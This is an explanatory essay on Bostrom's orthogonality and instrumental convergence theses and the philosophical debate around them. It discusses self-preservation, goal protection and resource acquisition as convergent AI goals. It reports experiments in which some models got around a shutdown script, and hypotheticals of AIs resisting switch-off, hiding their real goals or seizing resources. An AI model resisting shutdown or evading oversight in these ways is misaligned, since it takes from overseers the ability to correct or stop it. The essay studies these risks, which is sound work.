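# Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis in "The Superintelligent Will" and Superintelligence

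## The two theses: any final goal, similar means

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same things as means to them. Someone saving for a house and someone saving for a year at sea both want money, though neither needs to value it for its own sake. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the idea its most influential form in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*. He argued that highly intelligent artificial agents would probably seek their own survival and more resources, among other things, across a huge variety of possible goals. Chapter 7 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* covers the same ground for a wider audience.

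Bostrom's argument combines two claims. The orthogonality thesis is roughly that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a few means serve so many goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), John Danaher compared the case for orthogonality in *Superintelligence* with the one in "The Superintelligent Will" and found "little difference" between them.

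Bostrom's argument relies on five terms. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's deliberately odd examples include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating decimals of pi forever. An *instrumental value* is something an agent wants because it helps with a final goal, as an agent calculating pi would want a faster processor. *Intelligence*, in Bostrom's sense, is skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A route planner that finds the quickest way to the hospital and to the casino equally well has a little of this skill, whichever destination is chosen. A *superintelligence* reasons far better than any human and could out-plan every general, engineer and investor alive. If it also faces no significant rival, so that it can settle global policy alone, Bostrom calls it a *singleton*. The human counterpart would be a world government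 that nobody could resist.

Bostrom sometimes treats agents as maximisers of *expected utility*, a notion from decision theory. The agent puts a number on how much it wants each possible outcome, weights that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Suppose an agent assigns one unit of utility to each paperclip. An act with an even chance of producing ten paperclips or none has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent would prefer six paperclips for certain.

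### Almost any goal at almost any level of intelligence

Bostrom starts by warning that people picture other minds as variations on their own. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had brains that were nearly identical in build, so their minds are close together in the space of all possible minds, however different they seem to us. Even an alien would probably have motives related to food, injury or offspring, because it too would have evolved. An artificial mind need not have any of these motives. Bostrom thinks an AI that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

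Bostrom formally states that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can ...". He means that "more or less any level of intelligence" could, in principle, go with "more or less any final goal".

Bostrom says "more or less" because he admits some weak constraints. Complex motivations take up memory, so a very simple system may be unable to hold them. To have a motivation at all, an agent may also need to connect it to its decisions, which takes processing power. An intelligent agent that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

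Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong wrote more bluntly in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are too complicated for any agent to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He set such goals aside and defended the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. Anyone who denies this must make the strong claim that, for some goal G, no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue G. Even a human society desperate to design one, with a million years and enormous resources, would have to fail. Armstrong's case is weaker for machines that people could actually build. He thinks his arguments make the thesis more likely for those machines but don't prove it.

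Bostrom uses the word "intelligence" rather than "rationality" because many philosophers take rationality to require more than intelligence. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He prefers great suffering on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day, though when Tuesday arrives he minds the suffering as much as anyone would. Parfit held that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, able to schedule all his dental work for Tuesdays months ahead. Planning ability is what matters for predicting what a system will do, and a system that fails every test of prudence or morality could still be very powerful.

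David Hume's view of motivation supports the orthogonality thesis. Hume thought that beliefs alone, even beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an agent could learn any number of facts about goodness and remain unmoved. But Bostrom's case doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even have a mind so alien that nothing in it works like human belief and desire. Similarly, Bostrom argues that perhaps anybody who fully grasped objective moral facts would have to obey them, but an excellent planner could lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

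The orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are logically possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of humans. *Orthogonality*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, defends the thesis with the same proviso, noting that any given method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people defend the modest claim about possibility and then argue as though they had shown that intelligence and motivation will be almost unrelated in practice. The complaint is fair against anyone who does this. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis more carefully. It argues that an AI's great skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't *guarantee* that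 it cares about human welfare or dislikes power, so its makers should not be extremely confident about its goals before they deploy it.

### Whether one sense of "intelligence" will do

The best-known argument that AI endangers human survival uses orthogonality as a premise. Müller and Cannon (2021) set out the argument in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. It concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true on a charitable reading, but that the conclusion doesn't follow because "intelligence" has a different meaning in each premise.

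They argue that in the premise about control, "intelligence" means general intelligence like that of humans, but greater. They point to the definition in Bostrom's book, of an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain that matters. In the orthogonality thesis, it means only skill at finding means to a given end. Humans can reflect on their goals and give them up, sometimes on ethical grounds, so an intellect that surpasses them in nearly everything ought to be able to do so too.

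The argument faces a different difficulty if it relies on instrumental intelligence throughout. A chess program, however strong, considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond its task and notice that it needs electricity or that people might interfere. Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved version of a Go-playing program. Those who fear such a machine readily suppose it could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They never suppose it might realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, and allowing only the first two realisations seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

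Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the machine can entertain every one of these thoughts but need not accept them. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and because it is intelligent, it will conclude that the moon is not. It can also consider the proposition that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If the agent values only Go victories, then with the number of victories held fixed, killing all humans has zero utility, so the proposition is false by the agent's own measure.

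Häggström treats the revision of goals in the same way. A paperclip maximiser deciding whether to care about ecosystems instead would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to. Switching would usually lead to fewer, except in peculiar cases, such as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy paperclips unless the maximiser changes its goal. Dung makes the point more briefly in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, where he says that orthogonality is about motives, which are separate from skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without caring about their content.

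This answers the charge of ambiguity, but it presupposes that the AI has a stable final goal by which to judge everything else, and Häggström himself concedes "a bit of circularity" there. He also allows that most of his reasoning would collapse if three contested doctrines in ethics were true in the right combination: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels an agent to act on them. Dung doubts that even this would protect anyone. He argues that the doctrine that moral judgement brings motivation with it is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine declared killing wrong and then killed without hesitation, a philosopher who holds that doctrine would conclude only that the machine had not really made a moral judgement.

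In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) examined four criticisms of Bostrom's two theses, including ones based on moral realism and the messiness of human motivation. He judged the criticisms "far from conclusive" but serious enough to make the theory's predictions tentative.

A more recent objection comes from biology. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because evolved intelligence is tied to values from the start. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of organisms, but it affects which goals we should expect in machines only if machines acquire intelligence in a similar way. Dung gives some evidence that they need not. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by collecting reward, the same methods can train it to excel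 at more or less any reward function. Some video-game agents have learned to move in circles indefinitely, collecting points instead of playing the game as its designers intended. Dung leaves open whether the same flexibility extends to systems that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

### Predicting an agent whose goal nobody knows

Bostrom thinks it is possible to predict what a superintelligence would do even if it could want almost anything, and he describes three ways to do so. First, if the designers are competent enough to give an agent a particular goal that stays fixed, an observer can predict that the agent will pursue that goal, and will do so more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. Second, a digital mind copied from a human brain might keep that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.

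Prediction through convergent instrumental reasons, unlike the other two routes, does not depend on knowing where the agent's goals came from. Some reasons for action apply to a wide range of goals and situations, so an observer may be able to guess an agent's instrumental goals while knowing almost nothing about its final ones. These predictions also improve as the agent becomes more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to see what would help it.

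Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* illustrates the logic with a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. Every agent has a reason to press it, whatever their goals. No real object works this way, and how close anything comes is an open question. The reasoning is much older than worries about AI. Sharadin traces it to, among others, John Rawls, whose "primary goods" are things that rational people would want whatever their conception of a good life. Rawls used the idea to argue for principles of justice, while Bostrom uses it to argue that superintelligent AI could be dangerous.

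### The convergence thesis, clause by clause

Bostrom formally states the instrumental convergence thesis as follows: "Several instrumental values can be identified which are convergent in the sense that their ..."

"Several" promises a short list. Bostrom discusses five entries: self-preservation, unchanged final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. To "increase the chances" is to make success more probable than it would otherwise be. For some means X, the condition is

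P(goal achieved | agent has X) > P(goal achieved | agent lacks X).

The inequality can hold by a hair. X need not be indispensable, and having it need not be enough.

"A wide range" appears twice, once for final goals and once for situations, because something can be useful across many of one but few of the other. A boat helps with almost any goal on a flooded plain but with hardly any in a desert. A machine for bending wire into paperclips helps a paperclip-maker almost everywhere but is of little use to anyone else. A convergent value has to be useful across many goals and many situations. A wide range is still less than all, and Sharadin warns that finding a possible goal for which the usual means are useless does not by itself refute Bostrom. Such goals are easy to find. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible,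 and hoarding resources would just delay it. Bostrom does not measure how wide the range is or explain how to weight one goal against another, which makes the thesis hard to test as it stands.

Bostrom uses the word "implying" to move from what would help an agent to what agents will probably do. Gallow treats these as two separate claims, one about usefulness and one about pursuit, and denies that the second follows from the first.

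The words "likely" and "many" make the formal statement cautious, but Bostrom is less cautious elsewhere in the same paper. Just before the formal statement, he writes of goals that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue. The abstract says that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals". The formal version makes the weakest claim of the three and is the fairest one to hold him to. The book's version, which Gallow quotes from page 109 of the first edition, makes the same inference but replaces "many intelligent agents" with "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". "Situated" presumably means placed in particular circumstances, which would fit the earlier phrase about situations.

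Bostrom stresses that even if the instrumental convergence thesis is true, we can predict only that a superintelligence would pursue the convergent values, not the specific actions it would take. To get more resources, it might use a plan that no human would think of, possibly one that exploits undiscovered physics.

### Omohundro's drives

Bostrom credits the underlying idea to two papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in a conference volume in 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". According to Omohundro, such systems will model their own workings and improve themselves. They will clarify their goals, write them down as utility functions, and try to act as economically rational agents. Almost all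 will protect those utility functions from change and guard their internal measures of success against corruption. They will also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources, and use them efficiently.

Omohundro used a chess-playing robot as his example when he presented the paper in March 2008 (transcript in Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). He argued that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It will also break into other machines to copy itself and try to steal resources, even if nobody has built in any hostility.

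Bostrom's list keeps self-protection, goal protection, self-improvement and resource acquisition from Omohundro's. It treats rationality as part of cognitive enhancement and adds a separate entry for technology. It has no entry for guarding the internal measure of success, a need Omohundro illustrated with a robot that simply increases its own count of games won. Bostrom's claim is also more modest, covering "many intelligent agents", whereas Omohundro's talk referred to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system".

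Bostrom also rejects the word "drive", though he grants that it is short and evocative. It suggests an urge that willpower can sometimes resist, like hunger. He remarks that we wouldn't normally say a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, even though filing taxes is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would interfere with most other goals. People file because they can foresee what will happen if they don't. An AI that gathered resources for similar reasons would have no appetite for them, and, as Armstrong observes, it would stop as soon as it found a better way to achieve its goal.

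## Self-preservation, unchanged goals and better thinking

Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future has a reason to try to stay in existence, even if its designers gave it no wish to live. In many possible futures, the agent could make its goal more likely to be achieved if it still existed. Humans mostly value survival for its own sake as well, but an artificial agent might place no final value on it. Bostrom concludes only that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, such an agent would care about its own survival "to some degree".

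The argument for self-preservation applies only when an agent's goal concerns the future and its presence makes a difference to achieving that goal. A program whose only goal is to finish its current sum has no reason to keep running afterward. Someone who wants an oak to stand on a hill in a hundred years has a goal that concerns the future, but once she has planted the acorn and paid a forester, the plan can go on without her. Other goals require the agent itself to keep running for some time, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that an early shutdown reduces success at those goals by definition.

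How much the agent should care about surviving depends on what would happen without it. Suppose an AI that wants a reservoir kept clean puts the chance of success at 90% if it stays in charge and 88% if its replacement takes over. Its survival then adds two percentage points to the chance of success, so it should not protect itself in any way that would lower that chance by more. If the replacement would do better, the AI has a reason to step aside. John Danaher, in a second post on Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), adds that the reason for self-preservation lasts only until the agent has achieved its goal or is certain that the goal requires its own destruction.

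People often argue that a dangerous AI might resist shutdown because survival helps with a wide range of goals. The worry is that it would resist even when leaving it on would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the usefulness of survival cannot explain this behavior without further assumptions. An agent may have many final goals at once, and staying on can serve one while harming another. A household robot that wants clean floors and also wants to respect its owner's wishes has a reason to keep running and a reason to stop when asked. To predict what it will do, we need to know everything it wants, how much weight it gives each goal and how it settles conflicts between them.

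The argument also requires that the resistance extend to catastrophic situations. An existential catastrophe would badly set back many final goals, so an agent with such a goal might welcome being stopped. Thorstad says that avoiding this problem requires assuming either that agents place no final value on things like human welfare or that their other goals can often outweigh the prospect of catastrophe. Neither assumption follows from the convergence thesis. An agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi would satisfy the first, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't settle whether developers will build such agents.

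Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about how an agent's preferences affect what it does with a shutdown button. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by working backwards from its later choices, and doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. Under these assumptions, rather than leave the button alone, the agent will reliably try to stop anyone pressing it if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to get it pressed if it prefers the reverse. Thorstad responds that what an agent prefers can depend on whether somebody has made a request. His dog, for example, would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked.

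There is some experimental evidence that AI models resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose work Thorstad reviews, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to let the shutdown happen. Thorstad objects that this was a single task with no significant harm at stake, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. The results fit instrumental reasoning,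 but they also fit models that had received two conflicting instructions and followed the one about finishing the problems.

### Why goals matter more than bodies

A program can move to another machine or run as several duplicates, so losing one body may not hinder its work if another copy continues it. Bostrom imagines advanced software agents that also swap memories, download skills and rebuild their own personalities, until the population looks more like a "functional soup" than a society of lasting individuals. It might then be best to tell agents apart by their final goals. He therefore considers goal-content integrity, which means preserving one's present final goals, to be in a sense "more fundamental" than survival. For example, a paperclip maximiser would rather be deleted and leave a duplicate running than survive with the goal of making thumbtacks instead.

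An agent that wants paperclips will probably make more of them in the future if it still wants them then. So it has a reason today to prevent changes to that goal, including changes it might make itself. Danaher compares this to smokers who want to quit and set up incentives and constraints to hold their future selves to it. The reasoning applies only to final goals. An agent that buys steel wire for its paperclips should abandon that subgoal as soon as it learns that aluminium would do better.

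Even so, Bostrom describes four situations in which an agent may deliberately change its final goals. In one, which he calls social signalling, others can see what an agent wants and treat it accordingly. An agent might miss out on good deals because potential partners can't trust it to keep its side of the bargain. It could then make keeping its commitments a final goal, and let the partners check that it has.

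In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe a case in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI) has reason to change its own goals. The AGI wants Alice to play Nice rather than Mean, and promises her a reward for it. Alice foresees that the AGI will gain nothing by giving her the reward once she has played Nice, so she plays Mean. If the AGI could visibly rewrite its utility function so that breaking its word would greatly lower its utility, Alice would believe the promise and play Nice. The AGI makes the change because it expects to do better *by its old utility function*. This reasoning requires that others can at least partly observe the change and that their behaviour matters to the AGI. An AGI far more powerful than everything around it would have no such reason to change.

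Danaher finds the idea odd because he would expect the agent to keep its real goals "in reserve" behind a mask. Miller and colleagues agree that a successful pretence would serve the agent better. But the other agents know this and will look for evidence that is hard to fake, so a real change of goals makes sense mainly where pretence is likely to fail.

An agent can approve every change to its goals and still end up with a goal opposed to its original one. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance by each agreeing to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser now wants a universe without paperclips.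 It could have prevented this by making its second utility function reject any later change that was bad by the standards of the first.

Others may also care about an agent's goals in themselves. The agent may then have reason to change its goals to satisfy these people or AIs, as in Häggström's case of the paperclip maximiser threatened by a stronger AI. Bostrom notes that an agent might also change its goals to frustrate others' wishes.

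An agent may also have a final goal about its own goals. For example, it might want to become an agent motivated by compassion, and keeping all its present motives would defeat that aim. In Bostrom's remaining exception, an agent may delete part of its utility function to save memory and processing power if that part is very unlikely ever to affect a decision. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once it has proved the conjecture, it no longer needs the instructions for the other case.

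Humans seem less careful with their goals. Bostrom suggests that we often let them drift because we don't know precisely what they are, but he thinks we sometimes change them knowingly. Someone deciding to have a child may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't like children much now. An existing goal may give them a reason to accept this change. They may want to become a person who cares about someone else in that way, or they may want the experience and social role of being a parent, which brings the change of goals with it.

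The same is true of the other exceptions, which makes them less damaging than they look. Danaher worries that if agents can change their final goals so easily, Bostrom can't rely on stable goals when he argues that AI is dangerous. But an agent that changes its goals only when its present goals favour the change isn't changing them at random, and the two social exceptions apply only while others have some power over the agent.

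### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a deeper objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Bostrom's thesis concerns only means-rationality, and they argue that an agent can abandon a goal without being means-irrational.

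In a simplified version of an example from Southan, Ward and Semler, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She knows this and doesn't press it. On the first day she wants a blue wall and paints. On the second day she no longer wants one and stops. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

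An obvious objection is that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she doesn't press the button. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* anticipates this "delay objection" and accepts that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of means you will need later. It makes an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time Marian leaves the wall unfinished, finishing it is no longer her goal. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replies that someone is means-irrational if they fail to take a necessary means, no matter when the resulting failure occurs. On the first day Marian wants the wall blue, knows that this requires pressing the button, and doesn't press it.

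The critic has the stronger argument. A man who wants his granddaughter to inherit his house but never signs a will has neglected the means to his end, even though his plan fails when he is dead and has no goals. So the timing of the failure can't be what excuses Marian.

The objection is stronger when an agent gives up its goal outright. Someone who wants to be a concert pianist but stops wanting it after learning how much practice it takes is not incoherent. If instrumental rationality forbids only the combination of wanting an end and refusing the means, an agent can comply by dropping the end. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* separates this kind of coherence from decision theory, which some philosophers regard as the real theory of instrumental rationality. Decision theory specifies which means an agent should take given its preferences and its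 beliefs about probabilities, and it counts giving up a goal as another act with consequences.

A commenter named Petr illustrates the difference in the LessWrong discussion. Two acts each produce ten paperclips now, but one of them also switches the agent's goal to cakes. An agent that counts only the paperclips from its next step is indifferent between the acts. An agent that counts paperclips over its whole lifespan will refuse the switch. Another commenter writes the contrast as two quantities an agent might maximise:

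E[Σ V₀(sₜ)]  or  E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, V₀ scores that state by the agent's current goal, and Vₜ scores it by the goal the agent will have at time t. Each quantity is the expected sum of these scores over time. An agent that maximises the left-hand quantity has a reason to protect its current goal, while one that maximises the right-hand quantity would want to switch at once to a goal that is very easy to achieve.

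*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the left-hand kind of agent. It says that a system fixated on maximising a utility function, and intelligent enough to foresee that an act would alter that function, would never choose the act. "Never" is too strong, given cases like the promise to Alice, but an agent that foresees the loss of its goal, can prevent it, and judges the future by what it wants now will usually prevent it. The timing problem doesn't affect that agent. Gallow, who also uses decision theory, finds a bias towards keeping one's desires even when they are picked at random.

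Southan concedes much of this in the discussion, agreeing that keeping a goal normally makes success more likely and that AIs might care about the future in the way the left-hand formula describes. The paper argues against the claim that instrumental rationality *alone* requires an agent to keep its goals. Bostrom says only that the agent has a reason to keep them, which is compatible with Southan's concession. But when Bostrom predicts that agents will act on that reason, he assumes that they judge the future by their present goals. Southan points out that the convergence thesis was supposed to hold even for a superintelligence unlike anything we know, and an alien enough mind might not judge the future in this way.

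### When it pays to think better

An agent that reasons better will usually make better decisions, so it is more likely to achieve its final goals. Bostrom therefore expects many types of agent to seek cognitive enhancement, meaning improvements in their own rationality and intelligence, and to want many kinds of information. Formal models put a number on what a piece of information is worth:

value of information = EU(best choice with it) − EU(best choice without it)

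Suppose a paperclip maker must choose between two machines. Machine A always makes 60 paperclips. Machine B makes 100 if the wire is good and none if it is brittle, which are equally likely. Without further information, B has an expected output of 50, so the agent picks A and gets 60. Now suppose it can test the wire first. Half the time it finds good wire, uses B and gets 100. Otherwise it uses A and gets 60. The average is 80, so the agent should run the test if doing so uses up fewer than 20 paperclips' worth of output.

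In this model the value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the test result and use machine A. The value can be zero, however. If B could make at most 55 paperclips, the agent would choose A whatever the test showed. Bostrom warns that the model relies on idealisations that often fail in practice. It assumes, for example, that the agent doesn't value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake, and that other agents can't see into its mind.

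A game from Miller and colleagues shows how knowledge can hurt an agent that can't hide it. A castle is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is strong leaves it alone, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure only raids the surrounding fields. If everyone knows that the defender cannot lie, a defender who knows the castle is strong will say so, and the attacker will infer from silence that it is weak. If the defender loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, a defender who has inspected the castle loses 50 on average. If the attacker knew that the defender had never inspected it, silence would reveal nothing, so the attacker would only raid the fields and the defender would lose 10.

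Some improvements in rationality are useless to the agent that makes them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance that it won't. A bookmaker could sell them a ticket on each outcome for 60 pence, with the winning ticket paying £1. They would pay £1.20 and get back £1 whether or not it rained. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book and use it to argue that beliefs should obey the laws of probability. Bostrom replies that an agent that expects to meet no such bookmakers, or that never bets, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and may save itself the effort of correcting them.

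An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little need for knowledge of its own. Learning also takes time, effort and storage, which can outweigh the value of the knowledge. Some agents want to be ignorant of certain things, as a reader may not want to know how a detective story ends. Bostrom also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then has less need for complex information processing, so it digests part of its own brain.

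These limits matter least for an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. An agent that wants ten paperclips soon runs out of uses for extra intelligence, whereas one that wants as many as possible can always use more. If such an agent became superintelligent first, it might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and be able to shape the future of life from Earth and of any cosmic resources it could reach. Bostrom concludes that "at least in this special case" a rational agent would place a very high instrumental value on improving its own mind.

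## Better technology and more resources

Bostrom argues that agents will often have reason to seek better technology, which at its simplest means more efficient ways of turning inputs into outputs they value. A software agent might want faster algorithms to think more quickly on the same hardware. An agent that builds things might want methods that use less energy and cheaper materials. The agent has to weigh these benefits against what it takes to get the new technology, learn to use it and fit it in with what it already has.

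Whether a technology is "better" depends on whose goals we have in mind. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient but threatened to make handloom weavers' skills obsolete. Weavers who foresaw this may have had good reasons to oppose the looms. Bostrom concludes that "technological perfection", his name for this value, is widely convergent only in the sense of technology considered in a particular social setting and judged by a particular agent's final values.

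This makes the claim safer but less informative. If a better technology is one whose benefits to an agent outweigh all its drawbacks, then every agent has a reason to want it, more or less by definition. Gallow makes a similar complaint about defining "power" as the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs. Power of that kind is useful, but so are birthday candles that cost nothing. To predict that an agent will want rockets or robot factories, we need to know something about its situation.

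Bostrom fills this gap by considering a singleton, an agent with no rivals. It is never in the weavers' position, because nobody else can introduce a machine that damages its interests. It would have reason to perfect any technology that helped it shape the world to its liking. Bostrom thinks these technologies would probably include von Neumann probes, which are self-repairing, self-copying spaceships, and molecular nanotechnology or an even more capable manufacturing method.

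Even a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped, and Bostrom gives five possible reasons. It may foresee no use for the technology. Development may take more resources than the technology is worth to it, especially if it cares far less about the future than about the present. One of its final values may forbid that line of research. It may doubt its own stability; a world government, for example, might avoid inventions that would help rebels, or weapons that could wreak havoc if the government collapsed. Or it may have made a binding commitment not to develop the technology, which may still hold after it becomes inconvenient. A singleton also has no rivals to race against, which removes one common reason for developing technology.

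### Why a modest amount might not be enough

People usually seek far more resources than they need to stay alive. Some of the surplus buys comfort, but Bostrom thinks much of it serves social purposes, such as gaining status, friends and mates. He calls it "entirely unwarranted" to infer that a superintelligence with no social reasons to gather resources would settle for enough computers to run its mind, and perhaps a virtual reality to live in.

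The value of resources depends on what their owner can do with them. Uranium, for example, was of little use in the Bronze Age. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter, energy, space and time to almost any purpose. It could build computers to run its mind faster and for longer, create living things or simulated civilisations, or add backup systems and defences. Such projects could easily use more than one planet's resources.

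Mature technology would also let an agent acquire distant resources with little effort. An agent that can build a von Neumann probe needs only one successful launch, because the probe makes copies of itself, which make further copies. If every probe builds two more, the fortieth generation contains about a trillion of them, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of stars in the Milky Way. Expansion could therefore be worthwhile even if the agent placed very little value on the extra resources, provided that no other intelligent life was in the way.

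Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about one small region, such as its home planet, would have reason to acquire resources from elsewhere. It could use them to build computers that work out better ways of using what the region contains, and to build ever stronger defences around it. Each addition would help less than the one before, but would also be easier to acquire, so the agent might continue acquiring resources indefinitely.

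Bostrom also considers an agent that cares less about resources the later they arrive. Suppose it multiplies their value by some number δ, less than 1, for every year of delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so its resources can't keep growing exponentially, and the discount eventually outweighs the growth. From today's standpoint, the gains from a probe launched in 100 million years are worth almost nothing. It might seem that the agent should plan to stop expanding at some point. Bostrom replies that the cost of the distant launch shrinks in the same way. If a launch at time t costs C and brings in resources worth V after a voyage of d years, it is worthwhile when

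δ^(t+d) × V > δ^t × C, or more simply δ^d × V > C.

The launch date t cancels out, so if expansion is worthwhile now, discounting gives the agent no reason to stop later. The length of the voyage still matters, which Bostrom allows for with the phrase "modulo a constant factor". This factor can be enormous for an impatient agent. If δ is 0.95 and the voyage takes a century, the resources gained must be worth about 170 times the resources used for the launch. If it takes a thousand years, the ratio rises to about 2 × 10²². A very impatient agent might therefore never start expanding, just as it might not invest in technology.

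Bostrom expects most other singletons to build infrastructure that spreads out from the home planet in a sphere, at some fraction of the speed of light. The rate at which they gained new resources might rise roughly in proportion to time while their probes filled the disc of the Milky Way. Among evenly scattered galaxies, the rate would rise with the square of time, like the surface area of the growing sphere. The spread would end only when the accelerating expansion of the universe had carried everything else out of reach.

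### An agent that wants only 32 paperclips

Bostrom argues in a footnote that even an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could pursue unlimited resources if there were "no relevant cost" to it. After making the last paperclip, the agent can't be quite certain that it has counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specifications, so it can use extra resources to keep checking.

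Suppose, for example, that the agent sees a 1% chance that its count is wrong, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its confidence by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If checks use no resources, the agent always has a reason to do another. If each check uses resources the agent values as much as 0.01 points of confidence, the third isn't worth doing, so the agent stops after two.

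The argument therefore works only if there is no cost at all. An agent that wants nothing but 32 paperclips could plausibly meet this condition, because it doesn't care about losing leisure or money. But one other preference, such as a slight dislike of using electricity, could be enough to change the result. Gallow warns against assuming that costs will be low for a superintelligence. A cost is something the agent doesn't want, so this assumption is already an assumption about the agent's goals.

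Gathering resources could also endanger the paperclips. After two checks, the agent's remaining doubt is 0.01%, so all further checks together can gain it at most 0.01 percentage points. Suppose it wants the paperclips to last and would have to fight humans for the resources to keep checking. If the fight carried more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the paperclips, the agent would do better to leave the humans alone. In *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the book's later chapter on how AI might go wrong, the agent wants ten paperclips and finds it "always more valuable" to become more certain of the number than to stop. That is true only if checking uses up nothing the agent values and carries no risk.

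### When expansion would not pay

Bostrom limits his prediction of unlimited expansion in several ways. An agent may do better to use the resources it already has if it has no easy way to gather more or turn them into something useful, or if it competes with others of similar power. An agent that starts late may find that its rivals have already taken everything within reach. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* adds that in a world of many rivals, seeking power usually carries great risks and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life.

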